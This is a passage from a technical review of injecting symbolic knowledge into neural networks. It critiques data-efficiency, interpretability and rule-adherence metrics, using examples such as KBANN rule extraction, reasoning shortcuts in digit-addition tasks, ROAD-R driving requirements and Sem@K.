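where a₀ is the baseline's accuracy and a₁ that of the injected network. This is just the difference in accuracy multiplied by a number that is almost constant for each dataset. The published results from 2023 fit this closely. The last column of the table divides the gain by the difference in 1/a, which should give e · B:

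| Dataset | Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Published gain (KB) | Gain ÷ difference in 1/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | KBANN | +0.92 | 35.89 | 3,500 |
| | KILL | +0.10 | 4.09 | 3,700 |
| | KINS | −0.24 | −9.97 | 3,700 |
| Splice junctions | KBANN | −1.07 | −4,946.81 | 403,000 |
| | KILL | +0.11 | 553.89 | 445,000 |
| | KINS | −0.21 | −954.80 | 400,000 |
| Census income | KBANN | +0.15 | 1,653.79 | 791,000 |
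| | KILL | +0.18 | 4,016.90 | 1,600,000 |
| | KINS | +0.14 | 4,263.50 | 2,190,000 |

The gain has the same sign as the change in accuracy in all nine cases. The last column is nearly constant for the biopsies and the splice junctions, and rounding in the published accuracies can explain the remaining variation. It varies almost threefold for the census data, so something other than accuracy must have differed between those runs, perhaps the number of passes.

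Agiollo and colleagues conclude that injected networks generally need less data for a similar accuracy. The table does not support this, because a gain of 554 KB for KILL on the splice junctions means that KILL was 0.11 points more accurate, not that it used 554 KB less data. The units also make small differences look important, since the same change in accuracy gives a larger number of kilobytes on a larger dataset.

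The formula would mislead even if the networks trained on different amounts of data, because halving the data improves the footprint as much as doubling the accuracy. A network that reaches 90% accuracy with 100 examples has the same footprint as one that reaches 45% with 50, and a classifier that has seen one example and guesses by coin flip would rate as more efficient than either.

### Reading a learning curve

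Plotting a learning curve for each network avoids these problems because it compares the networks at several amounts of training data. The vertical distance between the curves is the gain in accuracy for a given amount of data, and the horizontal distance is the number of examples the knowledge saves for a given accuracy, as in the comparison of 15 labels with 75 on SciERC. The curves also show whether the advantage disappears or turns into a loss with more data, as happened with CCN+.

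Von Rueden and colleagues suggest summarising each curve by the area beneath it. This saves a researcher from choosing one convenient training size, but the result depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. With sizes from 80 to 16,000, the range from 80 to 400 takes up only 2% of a linear axis, so performance with scarce data would barely affect the area. A logarithmic axis gives the small sizes more weight.

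For knowledge embedding, the number of training patients who take each drug is a more useful quantity to vary than the total number of examples. The main promise of an embedding is that a drug few patients take can have a vector close to those of similar, common drugs, so that the predictor can apply what it has learned about them. To test this, a researcher could plot accuracy against the number of patients per drug, once with vectors from the graph and once with random vectors. The analysis would also have to account for how many facts the graph contains about each drug, because a drug that is rare in the patient data may be rare in the graph too. Its vector would then be unreliable, even though rare drugs are where an embedding should help most.

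## Does injected knowledge make a network easier to understand?

Ciatto and colleagues recommend injection partly as a remedy for the opacity of neural networks. Their argument is that people can read symbolic knowledge, so a network that has to agree with such knowledge is interpretable by design. "Interpretable" can mean three different things here:

- Someone who knows the rules can predict the network's outputs.
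- Someone who looks inside the network can tell what its parts compute.
- Someone who asks about a particular decision can find out what produced it.

A network can have one of these properties without the others. If a designer builds the first diabetes guideline into a fixed final layer, anyone can predict the network's answer for a patient with a glucose of 140 and a BMI of 33, but the layers underneath are as opaque as before. A KINS module stays readable even if training has removed nearly all its influence on the outputs. The statement "glucose and BMI are both above the thresholds" may be true of a patient the network classified as diabetic mainly because of age.

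### What each family leaves to read

A network trained with a penalty has the same layers and the same kind of weights as one trained without it, so its parts are no easier to read. Loss constraining can make outputs predictable, but only where a rule applies and the network follows it. The expert rules for splice junctions apply to 354 of the 3,190 DNA sequences, so even a network that always followed them would have predictable outputs for only 11% of the sequences.

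In *Symbols and Neurons*, a systematic review of symbolic methods for explaining deep networks, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) suggest that a network trained with logical constraints might report whether a rule's conditions played a part in a decision. But a program can check whether a patient's glucose exceeds 125 without using the network, and it could attach the same report to any predictor. The conditions explain the decision only if they also caused it. One test is to lower the glucose reading and see whether the prediction changes.

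Structure constraining gives some parts of the network a name and a known function. For example, if a fixed layer for class hierarchies raises "diabetes" from 0.4 to 0.7, we know it did so because "type 2 diabetes" scored 0.7. This explains the last step of the calculation but not why "type 2 diabetes" scored 0.7.

In KENN, the learned weight w of a clause measures how much the clause changes the prediction. When a patient meets both conditions of the guideline, the layer adds almost exactly w to the score for "diabetic", which multiplies the odds of that answer by about e^w. A weight of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4, and a weight of 0.1 multiplies them by 1.1. Stan and colleagues count rule weights among the explanations that a built-in structure can provide, as long as the structure can be inspected.

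The weight w is not a reliable measure of how far the data support the rule. It may be small because the data contradict the rule, or because the ordinary layers' predictions already satisfy it, so that training does little to raise w. A large weight is ambiguous too, because the ordinary layers can cancel the effect of a clause, just as they can cancel that of a KINS module.

Knowledge embedding produces the least readable parts. If TransE uses straight-line distance, its loss depends only on the distances between points, so rotating every vector by the same angle changes nothing that training can detect. In the two-dimensional example, a quarter turn has this effect:

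| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| "Treats" | (1.2, 0) | (0, 1.2) |
| Type 2 diabetes | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Metformin plus "treats" still gives exactly type 2 diabetes, although every number is different. So nothing ties a single coordinate to a property such as "lowers blood sugar". The distances do carry information, and a person can use them to list the drugs closest to metformin, but that list describes only the predictor's input and doesn't show how the predictor uses it.

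### Reading rules back out of KBANN

KBANN is a good test of whether a built-in structure stays readable, because the units that come from its rules start with a name and a definition. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, tried to turn trained KBANN networks back into rules. The obvious method is to search each unit for every set of incoming links whose weights together exceed the threshold. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of links, so they had to cap the search. The capped search still produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for recognising promoters in DNA and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions.

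Many of these rules were variations on one pattern, in which any M of N conditions were enough to satisfy the rule. Towell and Shavlik therefore designed a second method, MofN, to search for this pattern directly. It groups links with similar weights, sets each link's weight to its group's average, and drops groups that cannot affect the result. It then retrains the thresholds with the weights frozen and writes each unit as a rule.

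One example is a unit with three links of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. If its threshold is 11, two heavy links are enough to activate it (12.2), but one heavy link and all four light ones are not (10.5). The light links never make a difference, so the rule is "at least two of the three conditions on the heavy links".

For promoters, MofN reduced a network of about 3,000 links to nine rules. On new sequences, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the networks in both tasks, and more accurate than the original expert rules. Towell and Shavlik also measured how often the extracted rules gave the same answer as the network on the training sequences:

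| Agreement with the network | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 99% | 93% |
| When the network was right | 98% | 95% |
| When the network was wrong | 10% | 31% |

(The overall figure for promoters is slightly too high to be consistent with the two below it.) The rules summarize well what the network gets right but are a poor guide to its mistakes, because they form a different and somewhat more accurate classifier. Towell and Shavlik think accuracy improves because extraction removes many weak links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data.

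The rules also show how training changed the experts' knowledge. The experts had given two sites where a protein binds to the DNA, about 10 and 35 letters before the start of the gene, and a set of patterns for the twist of the DNA helix. The trained network did not use the twist patterns. One of the four original rules for the site at 35 letters did not change, and another extracted rule for that site requires any three of five particular letters. The others are weighted sums, in which some letters count for a promoter and others against it. Towell and Shavlik call the result "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the network.

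Injection probably made the rules easier to extract. Towell and Shavlik mention earlier work by Saito and Nakano, who extracted more than 400 rules for just one of an ordinary network's 23 outputs, even with a limit of four conditions per rule. The tasks were different, so this is not a controlled comparison. MofN also requires a network that was readable before training, and DNA patterns suit M-of-N rules particularly well.

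### When a unit outgrows its name

MofN gives each extracted rule the name that its unit had before training. The name is only helpful if the unit still means roughly the same thing after training. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable in their networks, but they list large shifts in meaning as a limitation of the method.

A unit's meaning is most likely to shift when the original rules lack a term that the task requires. Suppose a diabetes network has a unit for "obese" but none for family history, and family history turns out to matter. Training can then strengthen the link from "has a diabetic parent" to the "obese" unit until the unit switches on for slim patients with diabetic parents. Anyone who relies on the unit's name would then misread the network. Rule extraction would at least reveal the problem by producing the absurd rule that a patient is obese if a parent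 has diabetes. Adding spare hidden units lets the network represent the missing term elsewhere, but those units have no names.

Towell and Shavlik also tested MofN on artificial tasks for which they knew the correct rules. They damaged the rules, built a network from them and trained it on as many examples as it needed. On the simpler task, MofN recovered the correct rules in four of five cases and added some useless conditions in the fifth. On the harder task, the network could not fit even its training data for 7 of the 15 damaged rule sets. When the network did learn the harder task, MofN extracted exactly the correct rules.

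### Correct sums from misread digits

KBANN's rules define each intermediate unit by its inputs, such as particular letters at particular positions. Nobody can write such a rule for "a picture of a 4", so designers who work with images train a network to recognise the intermediate symbols, usually called concepts, and use the rules only to derive the final answer from them. The training data often contain labels for the final answers but not for the concepts.

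Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain how this can lead to reasoning shortcuts, in which a network reaches accurate answers that comply with the rules while giving the concepts the wrong meaning. Their example is a network that reads two handwritten digits, one at a time, and has to predict their sum. The rule of addition is built in, and there are only two training examples: images of 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and images of 3 and 2 with the answer 5. The table shows the intended reading of each image and three others that fit the data perfectly:

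| Image | Intended | Pairs exchanged | All different | Two digits merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The images of 4 and 5 can take any two values that add up to 9, which gives 10 possibilities, and the images of 3 and 2 can take any two that add up to 5, which gives 6. The two examples share no digit, so any choice for one pair can go with any choice for the other. That makes 60 readings that fit the data, 59 of them wrong. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, including this one, in which the values in one group of examples can change without affecting those in another.

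Additional information in training reduces the number of readings that fit:

| Information used in training | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The sums, and different digits must have different values | 36 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sums and the products | 4 |
| The sums, the products, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| The sums, plus two more examples (5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8) | 1 |

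The sums and products together do not quite leave only the intended reading in these two examples, although Marconato and colleagues state that they do. Reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 also gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20.

A driving system shows why wrong readings matter. Its rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops whenever it should, so the rule still predicts its behaviour. But when it stops for a pedestrian, the reason it reports is a red light that isn't there. If someone then reused the network in an ambulance and added a rule that permits driving through red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on with a pedestrian in the road.

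These shortcuts can arise only when intermediate concepts have no labels, so they cannot arise with the diabetes guidelines, whose conditions are all measurements. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats vacuous satisfaction as a separate kind of shortcut.

### How often shortcuts occur

Shortcuts can arise with penalties as well as built-in rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains that a loss that measures only the answer is just as low for wrong concepts as for right ones if both lead to the right answer, and that softening the logic usually doesn't remove these unintended solutions.

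In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested three methods: the semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks, and DeepProbLog, which reasons over the concepts in a built-in layer of probabilistic logic. They first trained networks to add two digits shown as images, using every possible pair of digits. Among the networks that fitted the sums well, 82.9% had learned a shortcut with the semantic loss, 100% with Logic Tensor Networks and 96.7% with DeepProbLog. These networks processed both images together, so they could, for example, exchange the two digits without changing their sum. When a single network read each image separately, none learned a shortcut.

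Reading the two digits separately was not enough in another test, where the training data included only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The table shows F1 scores (%) for the sums and for the individual digits. The entropy term rewards a network for using all ten digits equally often.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog, sums | DeepProbLog, digits | Semantic loss, sums | Semantic loss, digits | Logic Tensor Networks, sums | Logic Tensor Networks, digits |
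|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Some digit labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term | 98.1 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Both | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |

Random guessing would score about 10% on the digits. A score near zero with nearly perfect sums means the networks could tell the digits apart but consistently gave them the wrong labels.

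The same problem appeared with real street scenes. The network had to decide whether a car should drive forward, stop, or turn left or right, based on 21 concepts such as "obstacle" and "road clear". DeepProbLog scored 71.4% on the actions and 39.4% on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%. A network trained with concept labels but without the rules, which combined its concepts in an ordinary linear layer, scored 70.8% on the actions and 62.1% on the concepts. In this test, the rules did not make up for missing concept labels.

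### Remedies and their cost

Marconato and colleagues' overview compares ways of preventing or detecting shortcuts, including these:

| Remedy | Cost or requirement | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | Expensive annotation | May need every combination of concepts |
| Train on several tasks that share concepts | Labels for each task | Some sets of tasks still leave shortcuts |
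| Give a few labelled examples of each concept | Little annotation | Concepts must form clearly separate groups |
| Make the network reconstruct the image from its concepts | A second network | Digits can still exchange names |
| Process each object separately | A way to isolate the objects | Some exchanges still fit the rules |
| Train 5 to 10 different networks and compare them | Several times the computation | Detects shortcuts but does not remove them |

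Even with separate processing, a network can misclassify its inputs and still give correct answers. For example, if the task is to determine whether two binary digits differ, a network that classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will still be right every time.

Comparing several networks works because they tend to learn different shortcuts. If one classifies pedestrians as red lights and another does the reverse, their disagreement shows which concepts a user should distrust. A person can then label only those concepts, which takes less work than labelling all of them. A single network rarely reveals these errors, since networks tend to assign high confidence even to concepts they have misidentified.

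Large pretrained models could supply concept labels cheaply, but the overview cites tests from 2025 in which such models misidentified some basic visual concepts. On the street scenes, neither concept labels nor a few labelled examples per concept removed every shortcut.

A designer can also check a task for possible shortcuts before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a set of test tasks called rsbench, along with measures of concept quality and a tool that counts possible shortcuts. The tool encodes the requirement "every training answer stays correct" as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. Each solution is one possible reading of the concepts. The table of digit readings gives the exact count for a tiny case. The count assumes that the network processes objects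 separately, because otherwise the formula becomes far too large. A 2026 procedure instead checks whether the intended reading is the only one possible. In tests with rsbench, Bortolotti and colleagues found that obtaining good concepts was "a far-from-solved problem" for networks with and without built-in rules.

### Tests with people

Researchers have seldom tested whether people understand a network better when it contains injected knowledge. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025 and found that studies with human subjects were "scarce". Of the 273, 71 injected knowledge during training, mostly to satisfy constraints or make networks more robust. Towell and Shavlik judged comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions and by reading the rules. They did not test whether biologists could use the rules.

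The few relevant findings in the review concern how to present an explanation, and none shows that injecting knowledge makes a network easier to understand. Booth and colleagues found that people understand the same knowledge better or worse depending on which of several logically equivalent forms it is written in. Confalonieri and colleagues found that explanations can become easier to understand when they use terms from an ontology. Stan and colleagues conclude that symbolic form alone does not make an explanation comprehensible, because its length and presentation also matter.

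A direct test would give one group of people a network with injected rules and another group the same network without them. Each person would see some of the network's decisions and any rules or explanations that came with it, then predict its answers for new cases. The new cases should include some that the network gets wrong, because otherwise a person who knows the right answers could score well without understanding the network.

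## How can one measure whether a network obeys the rules it was given?

Researchers usually judge injection by accuracy. *Quality of Services*, a page in the documentation of the PSyKI injection library, defines the "standard assessment" as the injected network's performance score minus the baseline network's. The page also defines measures of memory, data efficiency, prediction time and energy, but it has no measure of whether the network obeys the rules. Yet Ciatto and colleagues describe injection as a way to let a predictor follow the knowledge its designers wrote down, which should give people more control over the predictor.

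A gain in accuracy is weak evidence that a network follows a rule. In the poker experiment, KILL raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, but the network still recognised only 0.2% of flushes. An accurate network can also contradict itself. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. The network had an F1 score of about 90% on a standard test. If sentence A implies B, and B contradicts C, then A must contradict C, but the network broke this rule in about 46% of the cases where its own answers made the rule apply.

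### Violations over all cases, and adherence

Suppose a test set has N cases, a rule applies to n of them, and the network breaks the rule in v. Two simple scores are

violation rate = v / N

adherence = 1 − v / n

In an example with 1,000 patients, 100 meet the conditions of the first diabetes rule. The baseline network breaks the rule for 20 of them, and the injected network breaks it for 10.

| Score | Baseline network | Injected network |
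|---|---|---|
| Violation rate over all patients | 2% | 1% |
| Patients for whom the rule counts as satisfied | 98% | 99% |
| Adherence | 80% | 90% |

The baseline looks nearly perfect in the first two rows because they include 900 patients to whom the rule does not apply. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* uses the standard definition, under which all 900 satisfy the rule vacuously.

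The violation rate equals (1 − adherence) · n/N, where n of the N cases meet the rule's conditions, so it depends on how common those conditions are. A network with 80% adherence has a violation rate of 2% if 100 of 1,000 patients meet the conditions, and 10% if 500 do. This makes violation rates from different datasets hard to compare. Unlike adherence, however, the violation rate shows how often a user will encounter a violation. If no case in the test set meets the conditions, the violation rate is zero, but adherence is undefined, which correctly indicates that the test provides no evidence.

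Adherence is often measured on few cases. If a rule applies to 100 patients, an adherence of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The second splice-junction rule covers only 31 of the 3,190 sequences, so one sequence changes the measured adherence by more than 3 percentage points.

Li and colleagues use both scores and call them global and conditional violation, where conditional violation is 1 minus adherence. One of their rules is that if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. They tested it on 100,000 pairs of sentences taken from image captions. Global violation, the share of all pairs that broke the rule, was 25.3% for a BERT network trained on 5% of the labelled data and 18.1% for one trained on all of it. Conditional violation, which counts only pairs where the network predicted a contradiction in at least one order, fell only from 62.4% to 59.6%.

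Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of pairs to which the rule applied, which fell from about 41% to 30%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from the network predicting fewer contradictions, which may have made it more accurate but barely made it more consistent. When Li and colleagues added penalties for breaking the rules, both kinds of violation fell sharply. A network trained with the penalties on 1% of the labels was much more consistent than one trained without them on all the labels.

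### When the network decides whether the rule applies

When a network itself predicts whether a rule's conditions hold, it can raise its adherence by predicting those conditions less often, without following the rule in any more cases. Suppose a screening network should refer every patient in whom it detects retinopathy, but it detects retinopathy in 100 patients and refers only 80 of them. If it stops detecting retinopathy in the other 20, its adherence rises from 80% to 100%, although it still sends the same 20 patients home.

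A researcher can guard against this in two ways. If the test data contain labels for retinopathy, the researcher can use them to decide where the rule applies. Otherwise, the researcher can report how often the network predicts the condition. Ahmed and colleagues used the second method for their Super Mario levels, where the number of remaining pipe tiles showed that the generator had not simply stopped drawing pipes.

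Even when the conditions are measurements, a network can adhere perfectly to a rule and still be useless. A network that calls everyone diabetic adheres perfectly to the first diabetes rule, but its adherence to the second is 0%. Testing both rules is not enough either, because a network that answers "diabetic" whenever glucose exceeds 112 obeys both perfectly, however many mistakes it makes on patients whom neither rule covers. Adherence therefore needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

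### Other candidate scores

When there are several rules, a researcher can measure the share of predictions that break none of them. This score suits outputs, such as routes, that are useless if any part is invalid, but it becomes stricter as rules are added. If a network breaks each of 243 rules in 0.3% of predictions, and the violations are independent, about 52% of its predictions break at least one rule.

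Average fuzzy truth uses the network's raw outputs instead of its final answers. Suppose that, for 100 patients who meet the first diabetes rule, one network always returns 0.51, while another returns 0.99 for 80 patients and 0.49 for 20. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first network has an adherence of 100% and the second 80%, but their average truth values are 0.51 and 0.89, which reverses the ranking. Including all 1,000 patients raises these averages to 0.951 and 0.989, because the rule counts as fully true for the 900 patients it does not apply to. Fuzzy truth does show that the first network obeys the rule only narrowly. But when the network also predicts the rule's conditions, the value depends on the choice of fuzzy logic, so results from papers that use different logics cannot be compared.

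Another option is to treat the rules as a classifier and measure how often the network agrees with it. This requires a default answer for cases that no rule covers, and the score then mostly measures agreement with the default. The splice-junction rules with the default "neither" classify 62.0% of the sequences correctly, so a network that classified every sequence correctly would agree with them only 62.0% of the time. Its score would fall because it found boundaries that the experts' rules miss. The same network's adherence, which ignores uncovered sequences, would be 92% (326 of 354).

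### Adherence to the diabetes rules

Magnini's thesis directly measures how well a network obeys its rules. For each diabetes rule, Magnini selects the test patients who meet its conditions, labels them as the rule prescribes, and computes the network's accuracy against those labels. The data describe 768 women, 34.9% of whom were diagnosed with diabetes within five years.

The injected network is a Logic Tensor Network. Magnini trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers, then continued training it with the two rules. It is compared with the same network without rules and with four standard methods: nearest neighbours, which predicts from the diagnoses of the most similar patients; a decision tree; a random forest, which combines many trees; and logistic regression, which is a single neuron. The figures are averages over 50 random splits of the data, with half used for training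 and half for testing. Recall is the share of diabetic patients whom the method identifies.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall | Adherence, first rule | Adherence, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 73.8% | 58.3% | 70.8% | 100% |
| Decision tree | 69.7% | 58.0% | 66.5% | 97.0% |
| Random forest | 75.8% | 59.2% | 76.6% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 76.3% | 56.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
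| Network without rules | 75.4% | 66.5% | 82.0% | 100% |
| Logic Tensor Network | 74.7% | 72.5% | 87.4% | 100% |

Logistic regression is the most accurate method, but its predictions follow the first rule less often than either network's. Injection raised adherence to the first rule by 5.4 points and lowered accuracy by 0.7. It could not improve adherence to the second rule, because the network already followed that rule without injection. Reporting only the injected network's adherence rates of 87.4% and 100% would overstate the effect of injection, since most of that adherence came from the data.

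The injected network also labelled more patients as diabetic overall, about 41% compared with 36% without rules, as calculated from precision and recall. Its precision, the share of its "diabetic" answers that are correct, was 62.0%, down from 64.4%. For every 100 patients, it found about two more diabetic patients and raised nearly three more false alarms. Magnini considers missed diagnoses worse than false alarms, which usually lead only to another test, so the exchange may be worthwhile. But any general shift towards answering "diabetic" increases adherence to a rule that concludes "diabetic", as with the network that labels everyone diabetic, the extreme case.

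### Driving videos with 243 requirements

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) provides a harder test. It adds 243 logical requirements to 22 driving videos. In each frame, a network has to draw boxes around traffic lights and road users and give each box labels for what the object is, what it is doing and where it is, chosen from a set of 41.

The requirements include 214 that forbid two labels from appearing together, such as a red and a green light on the same traffic light. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which uses the same data, gives two simpler examples: a motorbike cannot be a bus, and a traffic light cannot turn left. Most of the others limit who can do what, such as a rule that anything crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Two require every box to have a label for some kind of object, and every object except a traffic light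 to have a label for its location. Together, the requirements permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible sets of labels.

Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only requirements that every recorded label in the dataset satisfies. They even dropped the rule that nothing can move both towards and away from the camera car, because some labels break it by mistake. A network that predicted every label correctly would therefore obey every rule, so the dataset cannot be used to test what happens when rules and labels disagree.

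Three scores can measure how well a network obeys its rules: the share of predictions that break any rule, the average number of rules broken per prediction, and the share of rules broken at least once. A label counts as predicted if its output exceeds a cut-off. In a test of six video networks with cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9, each network broke at least one rule in more than 90% of its predictions at every cut-off, and the share reached 99% at the highest. Most predictions broke about two rules.

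These scores can differ widely for the same network. At a cut-off of 1, a network predicts no labels. Every prediction is then invalid, but it breaks only two of the 243 rules, the two that require a label. This suggests that many of the violations at high cut-offs are missing labels rather than contradictions. However, all six networks also made contradictory predictions, sometimes labelling a traffic light both red and green.

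More accurate networks did not break fewer rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues then tried to improve the networks with fuzzy penalties, with a program that corrects the finished predictions, and with both. The table shows the scores averaged over the six networks. Frame mean average precision measures how well a network finds and labels the boxes, with 100 as the maximum.

| Method | Frame mean average precision | Predictions that break a rule |
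|---|---|---|
| No rules | 29.57 | over 90% |
| Łukasiewicz penalty | 30.25 | no significant reduction |
| Correction with the fewest changes | 29.30 | 0% |
| Correction weighted by reliability | 29.64 | 0% |
| Łukasiewicz penalty and weighted correction | 30.35 | 0% |

The penalty raised precision by 0.7 points on average, so it worked by the standard assessment, but it failed to make the networks obey the rules. Correction removed every violation with almost no effect on precision. The gains in precision are slightly inflated, because Giunchiglia and colleagues report the best of three penalty weights and the best of nine cut-offs for the correction.

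The correction that changes the fewest labels lowered the precision of all six networks. The weighted version, which penalizes changes more heavily for labels the network usually predicts well, never lowered precision. Two methods that always obey the rules can therefore differ in accuracy, because a rule such as "not both red and green" does not determine which label to remove.

### Constraint accuracy and valid structures

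In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan report each network's accuracy alongside its "constraint accuracy", or how often it satisfies the rules. They trained the networks on parts of two image collections, with 10% of the labels wrong. The rules concerned similar classes. For example, if the output for "car" is at least 0.1, the output for "truck" must be at least as high as the output for "dog".

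| Penalty | Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, constraint accuracy | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, constraint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 84.3% | 79.1% | 48.7% |
| DL2 | 77.9% | 89.2% | 78.6% | 52.2% |
| Gödel, max(1 − a, c) | 75.4% | 80.6% | 78.8% | 72.9% |
| Product | 76.8% | 92.6% | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| Łukasiewicz | 64.6% | 97.3% | 76.1% | 87.8% |

They conclude that every logic improved constraint accuracy and slightly reduced ordinary accuracy. The table mostly supports this, but on Fashion-MNIST the Gödel penalty lowered constraint accuracy and DL2 slightly raised ordinary accuracy. The balance between gain and loss also varies widely. On CIFAR-10, the product penalty raised constraint accuracy by 32 points without reducing ordinary accuracy, while on Fashion-MNIST the Łukasiewicz penalty raised constraint accuracy by 13 points and reduced ordinary accuracy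 by 13.

The Łukasiewicz result also shows that merging the two scores into one can mislead. For each logic, Flinkow and colleagues tried 15 penalty weights and kept the one with the best combined accuracy. Adding the two accuracies gives 161.9 for both the Łukasiewicz network and the network without a penalty, so they tie. Multiplying them gives the network without a penalty a clearly higher score. Neither calculation reflects how serious a violation or a wrong answer is in practice.

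The same paper shows why constraint accuracy needs a baseline. In the original experiments with DL2, a similar rule held for 99.68% of CIFAR-10 cases after training with the penalty and 93.67% after training without it. For a different rule, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, DL2 raised constraint accuracy from 5.62% to 99.78%. The final scores are almost the same, but the penalty made a much larger difference for the second rule.

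For outputs with many connected parts, Ahmed and colleagues report the shares of correct parts, valid outputs and entirely correct outputs, as they did for paths on a grid. In another test, a network received a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and had to rank four more. It had 16 yes-or-no outputs, one for each combination of sushi and position, and the constraint required them to form a valid ranking.

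| Training | Correct parts | Valid rankings | Entirely correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 75.8% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Semantic loss | 72.4% | 69.8% | 15.0% |
| Semantic loss with entropy term | 71.5% | 96.0% | 18.2% |

Ranking the methods by the first column would put them in the wrong order. A network that answered "no" to all 16 questions would get 75% of them right, because only four of the answers are "yes", but it would never produce a ranking. A program that picked one of the 24 possible rankings at random would score perfectly on the second column, because its output would always be valid, but it would be right only about 4% of the time. Only the last column measures whether an output is both valid and correct.

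### Type-correct predictions from graph embeddings

A knowledge graph rarely contains if-then rules, but its ontology often states which types of things a relation can join. For example, "treats" might lead from a drug to a disease. Hubert, Brun and colleagues (2023), in *Sem@K*, use such statements to test embedding models such as TransE. For each test fact, they hide the head or the tail and let the model rank all entities as candidates for the gap. Sem@K is the share of the top K candidates that have a permitted type, averaged over all the gaps:

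Sem@K = average of (candidates of a permitted type among the top K) / K

Suppose a model completes "metformin treats …" with type 2 diabetes, pneumonia, aspirin, retinopathy and amoxicillin, in that order. Three of the five are diseases, so Sem@5 is 0.6. The usual ranking scores depend only on the position of the correct answer, which is first here, so they would be perfect. Hubert and colleagues illustrate this with two models that place the correct answers at the same ranks, although one surrounds them with entities of the right type and the other with nonsense.

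They define three versions of the score. The basic one needs an ontology that states the permitted types. For graphs without one, a second version accepts any entity that already appears in the same position of the same relation somewhere in the graph. The third gives partial credit for related types. If c and c′ are the candidate's type and the expected type, the credit is

2d / (a + b + 2d)

where d is the number of links from the top of the class hierarchy down to the closest class that contains both, and a and b are the numbers of links from that class down to c and c′. If a relation expects a film and the model offers a television show, both types lie one link below "work", which is itself one link below the top. The credit is therefore 2/(1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5. A park, which shares only the top of the hierarchy with a film, gets 0.

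Nobody can tell whether an entity without a recorded type is permitted. Hubert and colleagues removed such entities from the test graphs that have an ontology, so that Sem@K and the ranking scores cover the same entities. They found that some models were better than others at predicting the right types but did not necessarily rank the correct answers higher. For most models, they also found signs of a trade-off between these two abilities as training went on.

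Sem@K measures agreement with the ontology, which is a small part of what a graph contains. A false statement such as "Amoxicillin treats type 2 diabetes" can still have the right types. The score also applies to the model that produces the vectors, so a network that receives them as input could ignore them without changing Sem@K.

### When obedience lowers accuracy

A network can obey a rule too often if the rule has exceptions. The first splice-junction rule applies to 323 sequences and is right about 295 of them. A network that always obeyed the rule would be 91.3% accurate on these sequences. One that classified them all correctly would have an adherence of 91.3%, so any higher adherence guarantees errors.

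Even an adherence of exactly 91.3% can belong to a good network or a poor one. Consider two hypothetical networks that each follow the rule for 295 of the 323 sequences, and suppose that whenever they depart from a wrong rule, they find the right answer:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule where it is right (295 sequences) | 290 | 270 |
| Follows the rule where it is wrong (28 sequences) | 5 | 25 |
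| Adherence | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Accuracy on the 323 sequences | 96.9% | 84.5% |

Researchers should therefore split adherence by whether the rule agrees with the recorded label. Let s be the share of applicable cases in which it agrees, a₁ the adherence in those cases and a₀ the adherence in the rest. With two possible answers,

adherence = s · a₁ + (1 − s) · a₀

accuracy = s · a₁ + (1 − s) · (1 − a₀)

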